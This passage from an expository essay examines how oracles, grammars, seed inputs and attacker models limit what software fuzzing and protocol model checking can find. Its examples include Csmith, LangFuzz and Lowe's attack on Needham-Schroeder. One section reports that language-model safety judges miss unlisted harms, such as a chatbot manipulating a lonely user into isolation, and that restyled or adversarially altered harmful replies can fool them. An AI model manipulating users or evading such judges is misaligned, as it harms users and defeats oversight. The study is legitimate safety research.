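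A specification also can't help with effects it doesn't mention. A processor vulnerable to Spectre gave programs the results its manual specified, but the manual had no rule about what the cache might reveal. Processor testers have since tried to fill this gap with leakage models.

Anomaly detection does not need a written specification. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of Daikon, a tool that infers relations between a program's variables from its runs. A search can then flag any run that breaks a relation that held in the others. After thousands of ordinary heartbeats, such a tool might infer that the reply is never longer than the message. The search would then flag Heartbleed without anyone having thought of that rule beforehand. But the inferred relations reflect whatever the program normally does, so the search misses a fault that is present in every run. It also flags runs that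 are merely rare, which a fuzzer produces constantly.

### Language models as judges

Crashes reveal almost no misbehaviour in a language model, because a model that explains how to make a nerve agent returns text just as it would for a harmless request. Searches for such failures therefore often use another language model as a judge. The judge scores each reply against a rubric, which lists harms and explains how to rate them.

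Suppose a rubric covers weapons, hate speech and private data, and a model's reply persuades a lonely user to stop seeing his friends. The reply contains none of the listed harms, so a judge that follows the rubric will give it a clean score. The judge may well be able to detect the problem, and might even mention it in its output, but a search that keeps only the score will discard that comment. Like a set of sanitizers, a rubric covers the kinds of failure that someone thought to write down.

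Judges also miss harms that a rubric does name. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of a model's replies could raise the share of harmful replies that a judge passed as safe by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered the replies to fool the judges, some judges passed every harmful one.

SmartOracle's task ought to be easier. It is a group of language-model agents that decides which differences between JavaScript engines are worth reporting. One agent isolates the difference, another looks up the relevant rule in the JavaScript standard, and a third looks for reasons the finding might be a false alarm. The agents can also run code to test their conclusions. The system correctly reported 37 of 44 known bugs (84%) in one set, and 75% and 73% in two other sets. It also wrongly reported 24 of 136 harmless differences, a false-positive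 rate of 18%.

How useful these rates are depends on how rare real bugs are. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 differences from the 48-hour run were real bugs. A judge that recognises 73% of bugs and has an 18% false-positive rate would report 73 real bugs and 1,782 harmless differences, so only about one report in 25 would be real. People would have over 8,000 fewer differences to read, but they would miss 27 bugs. In practice, Srinivasan and colleagues found eight previously unreported bugs, and the engines' developers confirmed four of them.

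A judge of AI behaviour has less to check its verdicts against. Documents that describe how a language model should behave leave far more to interpretation than the JavaScript standard does, and running code won't settle whether a reply is manipulative. Such a judge is unlikely to be more accurate than SmartOracle, particularly on harms that nobody has described to it.

### The price of a looser oracle

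A narrow oracle finds little beyond the failures its designers expected, while a loose one can catch unexpected failures but raises so many false alarms that they are hard to pick out. Qian and colleagues met this problem when they tried to give OSS-Fuzz harnesses better oracles. They asked language models to propose metamorphic relations for ten libraries and build them into the existing harnesses. Some of the prompts included an example the researchers had written by hand: adding an attribute to an XML element should raise the element's attribute count by one. The models wrote 12,351 new harnesses, of which 10,607 compiled. A five-minute trial then eliminated another 4,379, nearly all because they raised an alarm in more than one run in 10,000.

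Most of the harnesses eliminated in the trial probably contained a false relation or a programming mistake. But the trial would also have eliminated any harness with a true relation that the library always violated. The 6,228 surviving harnesses triggered 1,528 distinct crashes in runs of three hours each, compared with two for the original harnesses. All but 62 were failed assertions, and Qian and colleagues warn that some may be false alarms. The number is impressive, but until someone reviews the crashes, it mostly indicates how much review is needed.

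Filtering is particularly risky for new kinds of failure, which tend to look like false alarms at first because no rule yet covers them. SmartOracle's instructions are to report a difference between JavaScript engines only if it clearly violates the JavaScript standard, and to consult a list of patterns that usually aren't worth reporting. This is sensible for a team that wants bugs developers will agree to fix, but it also means the system should skip a dangerous difference that breaks no written rule.

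A partial solution is to flag an effect whatever its cause, but only if it rarely occurs without a failure. Kettle's desync oracle, for example, flags any change in a response, but only if the response is otherwise stable. Crashes have some of the same advantage because healthy programs seldom crash. The difficulty is finding an effect that accompanies the failures one is worried about but almost never occurs without them, and nobody has an obvious candidate for manipulation by a chatbot.

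The benchmarks used to compare fuzzers may also discourage researchers from looking for new kinds of bug. Gopinath and colleagues observe that many benchmarks consist of bugs collected from real programs, all of which some existing tool or method could already detect. A fuzzer with an unusual oracle gets no credit for bugs that only it can detect, so these benchmarks may undervalue the tools best suited to this search. Gopinath and colleagues propose mutation analysis as a fairer test. It makes thousands of small changes to a program's code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and counts how many of the resulting faults the fuzzer detects. This should expose a weak oracle quickly, since many of the altered programs will give wrong answers without crashing. It still measures only faults that a small edit can create, which excludes anything like Spectre.

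## How do grammars and seed inputs limit what a search can reach?

A perfect oracle is no help if the search never produces an input that triggers the failure. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing*, make this precise by treating a generator as a program that reads random bits and turns them into a test input. If G(b) is the input that generator G builds from the bit string b, then the inputs it can ever produce form the set

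L(G) = {x | G(b) = x for some b}

Each input x in this set has some probability P(x) of coming up on any one try. If a failure occurs only on the inputs in a set F, the chance that one try triggers it is

p = Σ P(x), summed over every x in F

If the grammar can't generate any input that triggers the failure, the search never finds it, however long it runs. If the grammar can, and each try triggers the failure with probability p, the search needs 1/p tries on average, which may still be far too many. The same argument applies to the templates engineers use to build test programs for processors, and to the grids of categories that steer some searches for failures in language models.

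A coverage-guided fuzzer changes its probabilities as it runs, but it can only reach inputs that some sequence of its mutations produces from its seeds. The mutator in the OPEN example only replaces bytes, so it cannot produce a five-byte input from the seed AAAA.

### A grammar for a calculator

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which inputs a generator can produce. Here is one for testing a calculator program:

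```
Expr  → Digit
Expr  → Digit + Expr
Expr  → ( Expr )
Digit → 0 | 1 | 2 | ... | 9
```

The generator starts with Expr and keeps applying rules until only digits, plus signs and brackets remain. It can produce 7, 4+(2+9) and ((3)). It can't produce 5/0, so the search will never find the calculator's crash on division by zero. The missing division sign is easy to spot in the rules. It's harder to notice that the grammar can't produce (1+2)+3 either, because the second rule allows only a digit before the plus sign. If the calculator mishandles a closing bracket followed by a plus sign, the search will miss the bug, even though both symbols are in the grammar.

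The grammar allows deeply nested inputs, but the generator rarely produces them. Suppose the calculator crashes on 40 or more nested brackets, and the generator picks each of the three Expr rules a third of the time. The plus rule doesn't change the depth, and the other two rules are equally likely, so the chance of adding another bracket before the final digit is one half each time. The probability of an input nested at least 40 deep is therefore (1/2)⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. At a thousand runs per second, the average wait is about 35 years.

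The tester can fix this by changing the weights. If the generator picks the bracket rule 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time, it adds another bracket before the final digit 18 times out of 19. The chance of reaching depth 40 rises to (18/19)⁴⁰, or 11.5%, so finding the crash takes about nine tries on average. But only one input in 19 now has no brackets, down from one in two. Changing the weights also can't produce (1+2)+3, because the grammar's rules can't generate it.

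Real generators often have poor weights too. Tjoa, Garg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tuning Random Generators* that if a list generator is equally likely to end the list or add an element, half its lists are empty. They also tested a generator of programs in a miniature programming language. Initially, 66% of its programs were invalid because they combined values of incompatible types, and another 25% were valid but had the simple type "true or false". They wrote software to adjust the weights automatically. Afterward, neither the invalid programs nor those of any single type made up more than 0.5% of the output. On standard benchmarks, generators tuned for variety and validity found bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times faster.

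For some kinds of input, nobody can write a complete generator. Testing whether a tool fails to warn about programs that never stop requires programs that never stop, since otherwise a missing warning might be correct. Yu and colleagues prove that no generator can produce all such programs and nothing else. With such a generator, one could determine whether any given program stops by running it while listing the generator's outputs, and waiting until the program either stops or appears on the list. Turing showed that no method can do this for every program. A tester can generate all programs instead, but then has no general way to know which missing warnings are mistakes.

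### Why testers use grammars anyway

A generator of random bytes can in principle produce any file, but almost everything it produces is useless. Arithmetic expressions made of digits, brackets and the four operators use only 16 of the 256 possible bytes. A random five-byte input contains only those characters about once in a million tries (16⁵), and most of those inputs are still nonsense like `)+)4/`. The parser, which works out the structure of the input, rejects them before the program does any arithmetic. Starting from valid inputs helps less than one might hope, because small changes such as bit flips usually exercise only the parser's error handling, as Aschermann and Teuchert (2019) observe of interpreters.

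Godefroid, Kieżun and Levin (2008), in *Grammar-based Whitebox Fuzzing*, measured how much a grammar helps fuzzing. They tested the JavaScript interpreter in Internet Explorer 7, which splits a program into tokens (words and symbols), parses them, and generates the code to run. They extended SAGE, Microsoft's whitebox fuzzer, to work on tokens rather than bytes and to restrict its constraint solver to inputs that fit the official JavaScript grammar.

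When the interpreter runs `function f(){ }`, its execution depends on the fourth token being a closing bracket, so the fuzzer looks for a program in which that token is something else. The only other token the grammar allows there is a name, and the solver completes the rest to get `function f(id){ }`. If the fuzzer tries to replace the opening bracket, the solver finds that no valid program has anything else in that position, and the fuzzer abandons the whole branch. In two-hour runs, 29% of the fuzzer's requests to the solver ended this way.

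| Method | Inputs tried | Inputs that reached the code generator | Code generator covered | Whole interpreter covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 8,658 | 17.6% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Random inputs from the grammar | 7,837 | 72.2% | 61.2% | 11.9% |
| Whitebox fuzzing | 6,883 | 16.5% | 53.5% | 14.7% |
| Whitebox fuzzing with the grammar | 2,378 | 80.7% | 81.5% | 20.0% |
| Tests written by the developers | 2,820 | 100% | 91.6% | 58.8% |

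The grammar let the search reach much deeper into the interpreter, but random inputs from the grammar covered less of the interpreter overall than random mutation did. The best automated method covered about a third as much code as the tests the developers wrote by hand over several years, although those tests took more than two hours to run. Code coverage is also only a proxy for finding bugs.

A grammar can be too loose as well as too tight. The official JavaScript grammar allows the word "break" anywhere in a function, but the parser accepts it only inside loops and switch statements. The longer a random program is, the more likely it is to break such a rule. All of the six-token programs generated from the grammar reached the code generator, but only 9% of the 50-token programs and none of the 150-token programs did. So although the grammar includes long programs, those generated at random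 from it could hardly ever test anything beyond the parser.

### What Csmith leaves out

Csmith generates random C programs only from a restricted set, because its oracle does not work on all C programs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes the process. At each point in a program, Csmith picks a construct using a table of probabilities, checks that it is allowed there, and discards it if a later safety check fails. The finished program prints a checksum of its variables. A script then compiles it with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums. If they differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which.

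Comparing compilers' outputs to find bugs only works if the test program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which a compiler may do anything. It lists another 52 cases in which the compiler may choose between several options. Two correct compilers could disagree about a program that does any of these things, so Csmith is designed to avoid them all or to make the result independent of the compiler's choice. It also rules out recursion, so that no function can call itself forever. The 2011 version left out strings, floating-point numbers and dynamic memory allocation, though Yang and colleagues planned to add some of the missing features later.

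Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. They found wrong-code bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, but only in parts the proof didn't cover. An input needn't look exotic to expose a bug. For example, a version of the GCC compiler that shipped with Ubuntu Linux had a bug that caused a function of three short statements to report that 1 is greater than 255. Yang and colleagues credit Csmith's success partly to unusual combinations of ordinary features, which a fairly small grammar can generate in enormous numbers.

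Still, compilers were already known to produce wrong code, and other researchers had looked for such bugs by comparing compilers. Csmith's oracle detected the kinds of failure it was designed to detect.

Yang and colleagues also describe a failure that Csmith was designed never to reach. Google's Native Client runs untrusted code in a sandbox meant to stop it from harming the rest of the computer. After a routine code change, one of the sandbox's safety checks evaluated `1<<32`, which is undefined on a machine with 32-bit integers. The compiler then turned the check into an instruction that did nothing, as the standard allowed. This was a serious security failure, and arguably a more interesting one than most of the 325 bugs, because neither the programmer's intention nor the compiler was obviously at fault.

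A generator can sometimes produce inputs outside its intended limits. Donaldson recounts that researchers used Csmith, which is designed to generate C programs without undefined behaviour, to test Frama-C, a tool that analyses C programs for errors. They found fifty bugs in Frama-C, but Frama-C also detected undefined behaviour in some of Csmith's programs.

### Seeds from old bugs

For a fuzzer that mutates existing inputs, the seeds matter at least as much as the rules for changing them. In the Internet Explorer experiment, the fuzzers that needed seeds started from the same 50 short programs, which on their own covered 50.9% of the code generator. Two hours of random mutation raised this by 1.2 percentage points, and whitebox fuzzing without the grammar raised it by 2.6. *Fuzzing with Code Fragments* (Holler and Herzig, 2012) cites an earlier comparison on PNG images, in which mutation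 alone could miss a large amount of code because the original files lacked variety.

Holler and Herzig's fuzzer, LangFuzz, takes its seeds from the test suites that developers of interpreters maintain, because these contain many programs that triggered past bugs. It uses a grammar to cut the programs into fragments, such as expressions and loops. It then takes one test, typically replaces one to three of its fragments with others of the same type, and renames variables in the new fragments to match the surrounding code. It can also generate fragments from the grammar and fill any remaining gaps with code from the existing tests.

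In three months, LangFuzz found 105 new severe vulnerabilities in Mozilla's JavaScript interpreter and earned $50,000 in bug bounties. It also found 18 crashes in the interpreter for PHP, a language widely used on web servers. The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Input Fragments* gives LangFuzz's later total as more than 2,600 bugs in JavaScript interpreters.

Seeds from old bugs bias the search towards similar bugs, because most of each new test is an old test and the replacement parts often come from old tests too. The search can produce a program unlike any in the suite, but this is unlikely. In one of Holler and Herzig's examples, six of the eight lines came from an existing test of text matching. LangFuzz added two lines that changed the text being searched and then read back an earlier match. This crashed the interpreter and could have let an attacker read its memory.

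Holler and Herzig consider it an advantage that the seeds steer LangFuzz toward variants of old failures, since changing the context of an old failure helps detect incomplete fixes. Nearly all the bugs LangFuzz found were memory-safety errors, a long-established kind. The seeds may not be the reason, however, because LangFuzz counted only crashes and failed assertions as defects. It might have produced inputs that caused stranger failures and recorded them as normal runs.

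A hand-written grammar biases a search toward the language features it includes. Writing Csmith required choosing which features of C to cover, but not predicting which combinations would trigger compiler bugs. A seed corpus drawn from bug reports does contain information about those combinations, which makes the search more productive but less likely to find failures unlike those already known.

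### Ways of loosening the limit

The simplest remedy is to generate an input from the grammar and then damage it. Replacing one random byte of 5+0 with a random value produces 5/0 with probability 1/3 × 1/256, or one in 768, so a generator that has no rule for division can easily produce a division by zero. However, the calculator would reject well over 90% of the damaged inputs. In a larger file it makes sense to change very little, and Godefroid gives the example of a fuzzer that changes at most about one byte in every thousand.

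Another approach is to learn the grammar from sample inputs. Some methods generalise directly from the samples, some track how the program processes each part of them, and others train a neural network to estimate which inputs are likely. A learner that sees only 1+2 and 3+4 might conclude that a plus sign always stands between two digits, which would exclude 1+(2+3), or that anything can stand on either side of it, which would allow 1++2. Learning a grammar saves the tedious work of writing one by hand, but the result can omit kinds of input that are missing from the samples. In 2020, Godefroid considered machine learning for this purpose promising but still preliminary.

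Mathis, Gopinath and colleagues (2019) instead used the program's own parser to direct the search towards plausible inputs. This suits the problem well because the inputs that matter are those the program accepts, even if they differ from those in its manual or a collection of samples.

Seeds can also be generated from a formal model of a language instead of taken from people's programs. Donaldson's group modeled the rules that govern branches and loops in SPIR-V, a language for graphics processors, and used a solver to produce valid arrangements of them, including ones no programmer would write. The group filled in these arrangements to make working programs that recorded which path they took, and found numerous bugs in compilers from several vendors. The method needs a precise model of the language, and the solver handled large arrangements poorly.

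### Language models as generators

A language model is an unusual generator because it can, in principle, write any text that fits within its length limit. It assigns some probability to every possible next token, although many systems discard the least likely tokens before choosing, which reduces their probability to zero. The training data act as a vast seed corpus, and the model tends to write text that resembles them. Suppose a failure needs a program with five unusual choices, each of which the model independently makes 1% of the time. The model would make all five in one program out of ten billion, so at one program per second it would take over 300 years on average to produce one. A well-designed grammar that picks evenly among the same options would find this failure sooner.

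Some systems narrow the distribution further on purpose. FuzzGPT gives a language model programs that triggered past bugs so that it produces unusual uses of a library. The idea is close to LangFuzz's. FuzzGPT has a much better method of recombination, but probably the same bias towards known failures.

In VistaFuzz, a fuzzer for numerical libraries, Duan and colleagues use the model only to turn documentation into input specifications, and ordinary code generates the tests. Much of the benefit comes from capturing how one input depends on another. For example, a function that sums a table along a chosen axis needs an axis that the table has. Such dependencies appear in 40.1% of the functions tested. When the fuzzer was prevented from using them, the share of valid inputs for those functions fell from above 95% to between 31.6% and 52.8%.

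The specification is effectively a grammar that a language model has written, so it limits the search as a grammar would. VistaFuzz enforces only three patterns of dependency, and Duan and colleagues had to leave out 512 functions that lacked usable documentation or a usable description of how to call them. The bugs that developers confirmed are also of kinds that VistaFuzz's oracles were built to detect. These bugs are good evidence that language models can reduce the work of writing generators for thousands of functions, but they don't show whether a model can generate inputs that expose an unfamiliar kind of failure.

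Changing the prompt is the easiest way to change what a model is likely to write. Kettle's desync system used fragments of technical standards as prompts, which presumably made some obscure ideas much more likely than if he had simply asked for new attacks.

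## Did model checkers find new kinds of attack on protocols believed sound?

A model checker takes a simplified description of a system and checks every state the description allows for violations of a stated rule, whereas a fuzzer tries only a sample of the possible inputs. Since the 1990s, researchers have applied model checkers to cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that two parties use to set up secure communication. These protocols are a good place to look for surprises because experts had studied some of them for years and published proofs that they worked.

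Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, illustrates the idea with a car key fob. The first fobs sent a fixed secret code, so a thief could record the signal and replay it later. In a safer design, the fob sends an unlock request, and the car replies with a random number encrypted under a key that only the two share. The fob decrypts the number and sends it back. An old recording is useless because the car generates a new number every time. Cryptographers call such a single-use number a nonce.

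### The attacker as a set of rules

The standard attacker in protocol analysis comes from a 1983 paper by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. In the Dolev-Yao model, as Paulson describes it, the attacker controls the network and can copy, reroute, delete and create messages. He is also an ordinary user of the system, with his own name and keys, but he can't guess a nonce or break encryption. Paulson rules out broken encryption on the grounds that no protocol could survive it and that the attacks of interest get round encryption.

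Gavin Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), writes these powers as a few rules. Let *S* be the set of messages the attacker has seen or knew from the start, and let S ⊢ m mean that he can produce message m from *S*. {m}k is m encrypted with key k, and k⁻¹ is the key that decrypts it.

- If m is in S, then S ⊢ m.
- S ⊢ (m, m′) exactly when S ⊢ m and S ⊢ m′. He can join messages and split them.
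- If S ⊢ m and S ⊢ k, then S ⊢ {m}k. He can encrypt with any key he has.
- If S ⊢ {m}k and S ⊢ k⁻¹, then S ⊢ m. He can decrypt only with the matching key.

With public-key encryption, everyone knows each user's k, but only that user has k⁻¹.

The rules turn a protocol into a state machine. Each state records how far the honest parties have got and what the attacker has learned. The tool tries every possible next step from each state: an honest party sends its next message, or the attacker intercepts a message, replays one or makes up a new one that the rules allow. The analyst also supplies a property, for instance that Bob accepts a session with Alice only if Alice tried to start one with him. If the tool reaches a state that breaks the property, the path to that state is an attack. The property is the search's oracle, and the search can reach only messages that the rules allow.

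Lowe's tool, FDR, could search only a fixed number of protocol runs. Some later tools, such as ProVerif, can represent the protocol and the attacker differently, though *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017) warns that these tools may never finish.

### The Needham-Schroeder protocol and its proof

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed a protocol by which two users prove their identities to each other with public keys. It has seven messages, but four of them only fetch the public keys from a server. If Alice (A) and Bob (B) already have each other's keys, Ka and Kb, three messages remain:

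1. A → B: {Na, A}Kb
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}Ka
3. A → B: {Nb}Kb

Alice sends Bob her name and a nonce, Na, in a message that only Bob can decrypt. When Na comes back, she concludes that Bob is there. Bob's reply also contains his own nonce, Nb, which only Alice can read. When Nb comes back in the third message, Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice.

In *A Logic of Authentication* (1989), Burrows, Abadi and Needham gave this argument a formal proof. Their system, BAN logic, tracks what each party is entitled to believe. For example, if Alice believes that only she and Bob know a secret, and she receives an encrypted message containing it, she may believe that Bob sent the message. If the message also contains something fresh, she may believe that he sent it recently. Burrows and colleagues applied such rules to each message in turn and derived that both parties end up knowing two shared secrets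 and that each knows the other accepts them.

The logic was good at exposing replays of old messages. It showed that the full protocol relies on a surprising assumption, that each party must take the server's message with the other's public key to be fresh. Otherwise, an attacker could replay an old key that he had since compromised, a weakness Denning and Sacco had pointed out in 1981. The analysis found no flaw in the three messages above.

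### Lowe's attack

Lowe (1995) showed in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* that one user can impersonate another. Suppose Alice (A) starts an ordinary session with Charlie (C), who has an account on the network but is dishonest. C(A) below means Charlie posing as Alice.

| Step | Message | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → C: {Na, A}Kc | Alice opens a session with Charlie, who decrypts the message and learns Na. |
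| 2 | C(A) → B: {Na, A}Kb | Charlie encrypts the same contents for Bob and opens a second session in Alice's name. |
| 3 | B → C(A): {Na, Nb}Ka | Bob replies to Alice. Charlie intercepts the reply but can't read it. |
| 4 | C → A: {Na, Nb}Ka | Charlie passes it on unchanged. Alice finds Na in it and takes it for Charlie's own reply. |
| 5 | A → C: {Nb}Kc | Alice completes her session with Charlie, which gives him Nb. |
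| 6 | C(A) → B: {Nb}Kb | Charlie returns Nb to Bob, who now believes that he is talking to Alice. |

Charlie gets Alice to decrypt Bob's message for him, so he doesn't need to break any encryption. Alice follows the protocol throughout. The damage could be serious, because Burrows and colleagues had suggested that the two nonces could authenticate later messages. If Bob is a bank, Charlie can send him both nonces with an instruction to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to Charlie's.

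The attack works because nothing in Bob's reply identifies it as his. Lowe's correction adds one field:

2′. B → A: {B, Na, Nb}Ka

In step 4, Alice would now find Bob's name in a message that should contain Charlie's, and stop. Charlie can't change the name because he can't decrypt the message.

### What FDR found and what Lowe did by hand

The 1995 paper doesn't mention any software, but Lowe writes in the 1996 paper that he used FDR to discover the attack. The abstract of a talk he gave at the University of Cambridge also credits FDR, as does Meadows, who had discussed the work with him, in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* (1996). These accounts don't rule out that Lowe suspected a flaw before he ran the tool.

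Lowe described Alice, Bob and the attacker as small programs and wrote two properties, one for each direction of authentication. FDR confirmed that Alice can be sure of Bob. When it checked whether Bob can be sure of Alice, it returned a trace of eight events: Alice's request for a session with Charlie, a note that her run had begun, and the six messages in the table. After these events, Bob commits to a session with Alice that she never tried to open.

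Lowe then checked the corrected protocol. FDR found no attack on a system with one initiator and one responder who each had a single nonce. This didn't rule out attacks with more users or sessions, so Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one. His argument works backwards from the attacker's answer to Bob's challenge, which requires Nb. Since the attacker can't decrypt Bob's reply to get Nb, he must replay the reply to Alice. But the reply now names Bob, so Alice accepts it only if she is trying to talk to Bob, in which case Bob is right to believe he is talking to her.

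According to Meadows, FDR took about thirty seconds to check each property of the corrected protocol and generated 251 states. The original protocol differs by one field, so its search was presumably about as small. Someone could have worked through that many states on paper at any time since 1978. People more likely missed the attack because few had thought to include Charlie among the users.

### Why the earlier proof missed it

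Needham and Schroeder assumed a powerful intruder, who could put a computer on every communication path and alter, copy, replay or invent messages. But they offered their protocol to "principals that choose to communicate securely", which doesn't describe Charlie. Burrows and colleagues also wrote that they did not try to deal with untrustworthy parties. Their proof assumes that Bob believes from the start that Nb is a secret between him and Alice. In Lowe's attack, that belief is false, because Alice sends Nb to Charlie in step 5.

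The proof also has a subtler gap, which lies in how Burrows and colleagues translated each message into a logical formula before applying their rules. The real second message contains two numbers, but the translated one contains the statement that Nb is a secret shared by A and B. The translation thus adds Bob's name, and its absence from the real message is what makes the attack possible. Burrows and colleagues acknowledged that their formulas express beliefs with no counterpart in the actual messages, and justified this on the grounds that nobody would send the messages without holding the beliefs. That is true of Bob, but Charlie can forward Bob's message without holding any of them.

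Paulson recalls that Needham was "jolly annoyed" by Lowe's attack. Needham held that the protocol did what he and Schroeder had said it would, and Paulson agrees that it is correct by its own design criteria and fails only under the Dolev-Yao model. This seems right historically, but a bank using the protocol would still have been vulnerable to a dishonest customer.

Lowe's attack was a very influential variant of a known kind of failure. Dolev and Yao had put a dishonest user in their model twelve years earlier, and the danger of leaving out a name was also known. Needham and Schroeder had warned, about a different protocol in the same paper, that if the server's reply omitted the recipient's name, an intruder could trick Alice into talking to the wrong person. In 1994 Abadi and Needham published the general principle that a message should name a party whose identity is essential to its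 meaning, and Lowe cites it in support of his correction. A designer who followed that principle would have prevented the attack. Lowe added a new route, in which a dishonest user answers one person's challenge with the unwitting help of another. He had built the search to look for failures of authentication, and FDR detected this one without help.

### Three later cases

Model checking later found flaws in systems that millions of people used. In 2008, Alessandro Armando and colleagues analysed the single sign-on system for Google Apps, which was based on a standard called SAML. With single sign-on, a user logs in to an identity provider, which then vouches for her to other sites. Assuming that one of those sites was dishonest, they used their model checker, SATMC, to find that it could reuse the identity provider's signed statement to enter the user's account at Google. They reproduced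 the attack on a working installation. The standard required the statement to name the site it was for, but Google's version left this out. Google corrected its implementation.

This is Lowe's attack on a different protocol. A dishonest participant passes on a genuine message that does not name its intended recipient. Google had not known about the flaw, and SATMC found it automatically, but protocol analysts had understood the mechanism for over a decade.

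In 2016, while engineers were redesigning TLS as version 1.3, Cas Cremers and colleagues analysed the tenth draft with a tool called Tamarin. The draft met the properties they checked. They then added a planned feature that let a server ask a client to prove its identity late in a connection, and found that an attacker could impersonate a client in a resumed session. Once again, Alice connects to Charlie while Charlie connects to Bob. Charlie makes the two connections look the same, so Alice's signature on one is also valid on the other. The designers changed later drafts to tie the signature more closely to one connection. The combination of features was new, but the triple-handshake attack of 2014 had already used a similar relay against older versions of TLS. The 2016 attack was therefore a variant too, and the search that found it was designed to look for authentication failures.

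In 2018, David Basin and colleagues used Tamarin to examine how phones and networks authenticate each other in 5G. Much of their work was turning the standard's prose into exact properties. They then used the tool to find the weakest assumptions under which each property held. Some critical properties held only under assumptions that the standard didn't state, such as a final step in which the phone and the network confirm that they have the same key. They also found that an active attacker could still track a subscriber by replaying an old challenge and seeing which error the phone returned, an attack that researchers had described for 3G in 2012. Basin and colleagues recommended specific fixes and proved them secure. Their most useful finding may have been the list of missing assumptions, which is hard to classify as an attack.

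### Giving the attacker new powers

In all these cases, the tools modeled an attacker much like Dolev and Yao's. People found more unusual attacks when they changed what the attacker could do or what the honest parties could notice.

In 1996, Meadows ran her own tool, the NRL Protocol Analyzer, on the Needham-Schroeder protocol, and it reproduced Lowe's attack and found several others. The tool starts from an insecure final state and works backwards to see how one could reach it. Unlike Lowe, Meadows did not assume that users can tell a name from a nonce. In one of the new attacks, Charlie poses as Alice and opens a session with Bob, who replies with {Nc, Nb}Ka. Charlie sends this reply to Alice as the first message of a new session, where the second field should be the sender's name. Alice takes Nb for a name and sends the key server an unencrypted request for the public key of a user called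 Nb. Charlie reads Nb off the network and uses it to complete his session with Bob.

This attack doesn't require Alice to start a session with anyone dishonest, so it would work even for the kind of intruder Needham and Schroeder had in mind, as long as Alice can't tell names from nonces. Meadows points out that FDR missed it because Lowe had made different assumptions and left out the key server, not because of a defect in the tool. Her own tool found no attack on Lowe's corrected protocol, even if users confused names with nonces. The extra field gives the three encrypted messages different numbers of items, so Charlie can't pass one off as another.

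Researchers dispute whether such attacks count as discoveries. Paulson complains that the reward for finding new attacks led researchers to publish impossible ones. He has seen attacks that put two nonces in a field with room for one, and heard a student present one that put random junk in a timestamp. Real software would reject both. Meadows accepts that proper formatting usually prevents confusion between names and nonces, but argues that her results at least indicate where the formatting matters. Her defence is reasonable, but it also means that a looser model has the same drawback as a looser oracle, because someone must check whether each attack could really happen.

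A model can also be too strict. Paulson proved the security of a protocol for authenticating a group of users. To get around American export controls, its designers had not encrypted the keys but combined them with random-looking values using exclusive-or, a simple operation on bits. Paulson had no way to reason about exclusive-or, so he verified a version that used ordinary encryption. In the real version, any one dishonest member of the group could obtain every session key from a run of the protocol.

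The choice of model can determine whether a flaw exists. Paulson's *The Descent of BAN* describes a protocol for signing contracts fairly, in which a trusted third party keeps evidence for both sides. Gürgens and Rudolph found that Alice could reuse an old session number after the third party had deleted its records, which left her with proof of Bob's involvement and Bob with no proof of hers. The attack fails in a typical formal model, which gives the third party unlimited storage.

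Lowe was careful to state this sort of limit on his own proof. Some methods of encryption allow an attacker to cut an encrypted message into smaller encrypted messages. In his notation, this adds a rule:

If S ⊢ {(m, m′)}k, then S ⊢ {m}k and S ⊢ {m′}k.

Lowe writes that his proof no longer applies under this rule. He had good reason to mention this, because Boyd had published examples in 1990 of attacks on protocols that used such encryption.

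Two more recent projects added rules of this kind systematically. The first, *Seems Legit* by Dennis Jackson and colleagues (2019), deals with digital signatures. The usual definition of a secure signature scheme is that nobody can forge your signature on a new message. It doesn't stop an attacker from constructing a second public key that fits a signature you have already made, then claiming the signature is his. Protocol models had always assumed that a signature fits only one key. Jackson and colleagues removed this assumption and others like it from Tamarin, which then found new attacks on two protocols, DRKey and WS-Security, that earlier analyses had proven secure.

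This search found failures that the older models had excluded completely, but people had to know about the weakness before they could add it to the models. Cryptographers had described it in 1999, and in 2015 Andrew Ayer used it to break a draft of the protocol that Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, uses to issue website certificates. Jackson and colleagues built their search to find more attacks of this kind. The attacks on DRKey and WS-Security are therefore new instances of a class that people had discovered by hand.

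The second project, *Hash Gone Bad* by Vincent Cheval and colleagues (2023), does the same for hash functions. A hash function reduces a message of any length to a short fingerprint, and protocol models treat it as perfect. Real ones often aren't. For some of them, an attacker who knows only the fingerprint of a secret message can work out the fingerprint of that message with extra text on the end. Leaving aside some padding, the rule is:

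If S ⊢ h(m) and S ⊢ m′, then S ⊢ h(m, m′).

Cheval and colleagues modelled this weakness and several others, including collisions, in which two messages have the same fingerprint. The extended versions of Tamarin and ProVerif rediscovered every previously reported attack on the protocols in the study and found some new ones. Cheval and colleagues call the new attacks variants. They are also variants in the sense used here, because cryptographers had already documented the weaknesses, the search was built around them, and the tools detected the resulting violations.

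The tools are very good at finding what follows from a new rule about what an attacker can do, including combinations of messages that experts had missed for years, but none of them produced such a rule. FDR could search its 251 states in thirty seconds, but it could not have found that an attacker might cut up an encrypted message, because no sequence of steps in the model includes that action. In each case, someone added the attacker's new power after studying how real encryption, signatures or hash functions behave.

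Language models could in principle take over this part of the work, since they can read about weaknesses in real cryptography and write models that include them. *CryptoFormalEval*, an early test by Cristian Curaba and colleagues (2024), measured whether language models could find flaws in unfamiliar protocols using Tamarin. The researchers already knew the flaws, so the test measures skill at modelling but doesn't show whether a language model would think of a new power for the attacker. Most published protocol models use the Dolev-Yao attacker, and a language model trained on them will probably use it too unless asked for a different one.

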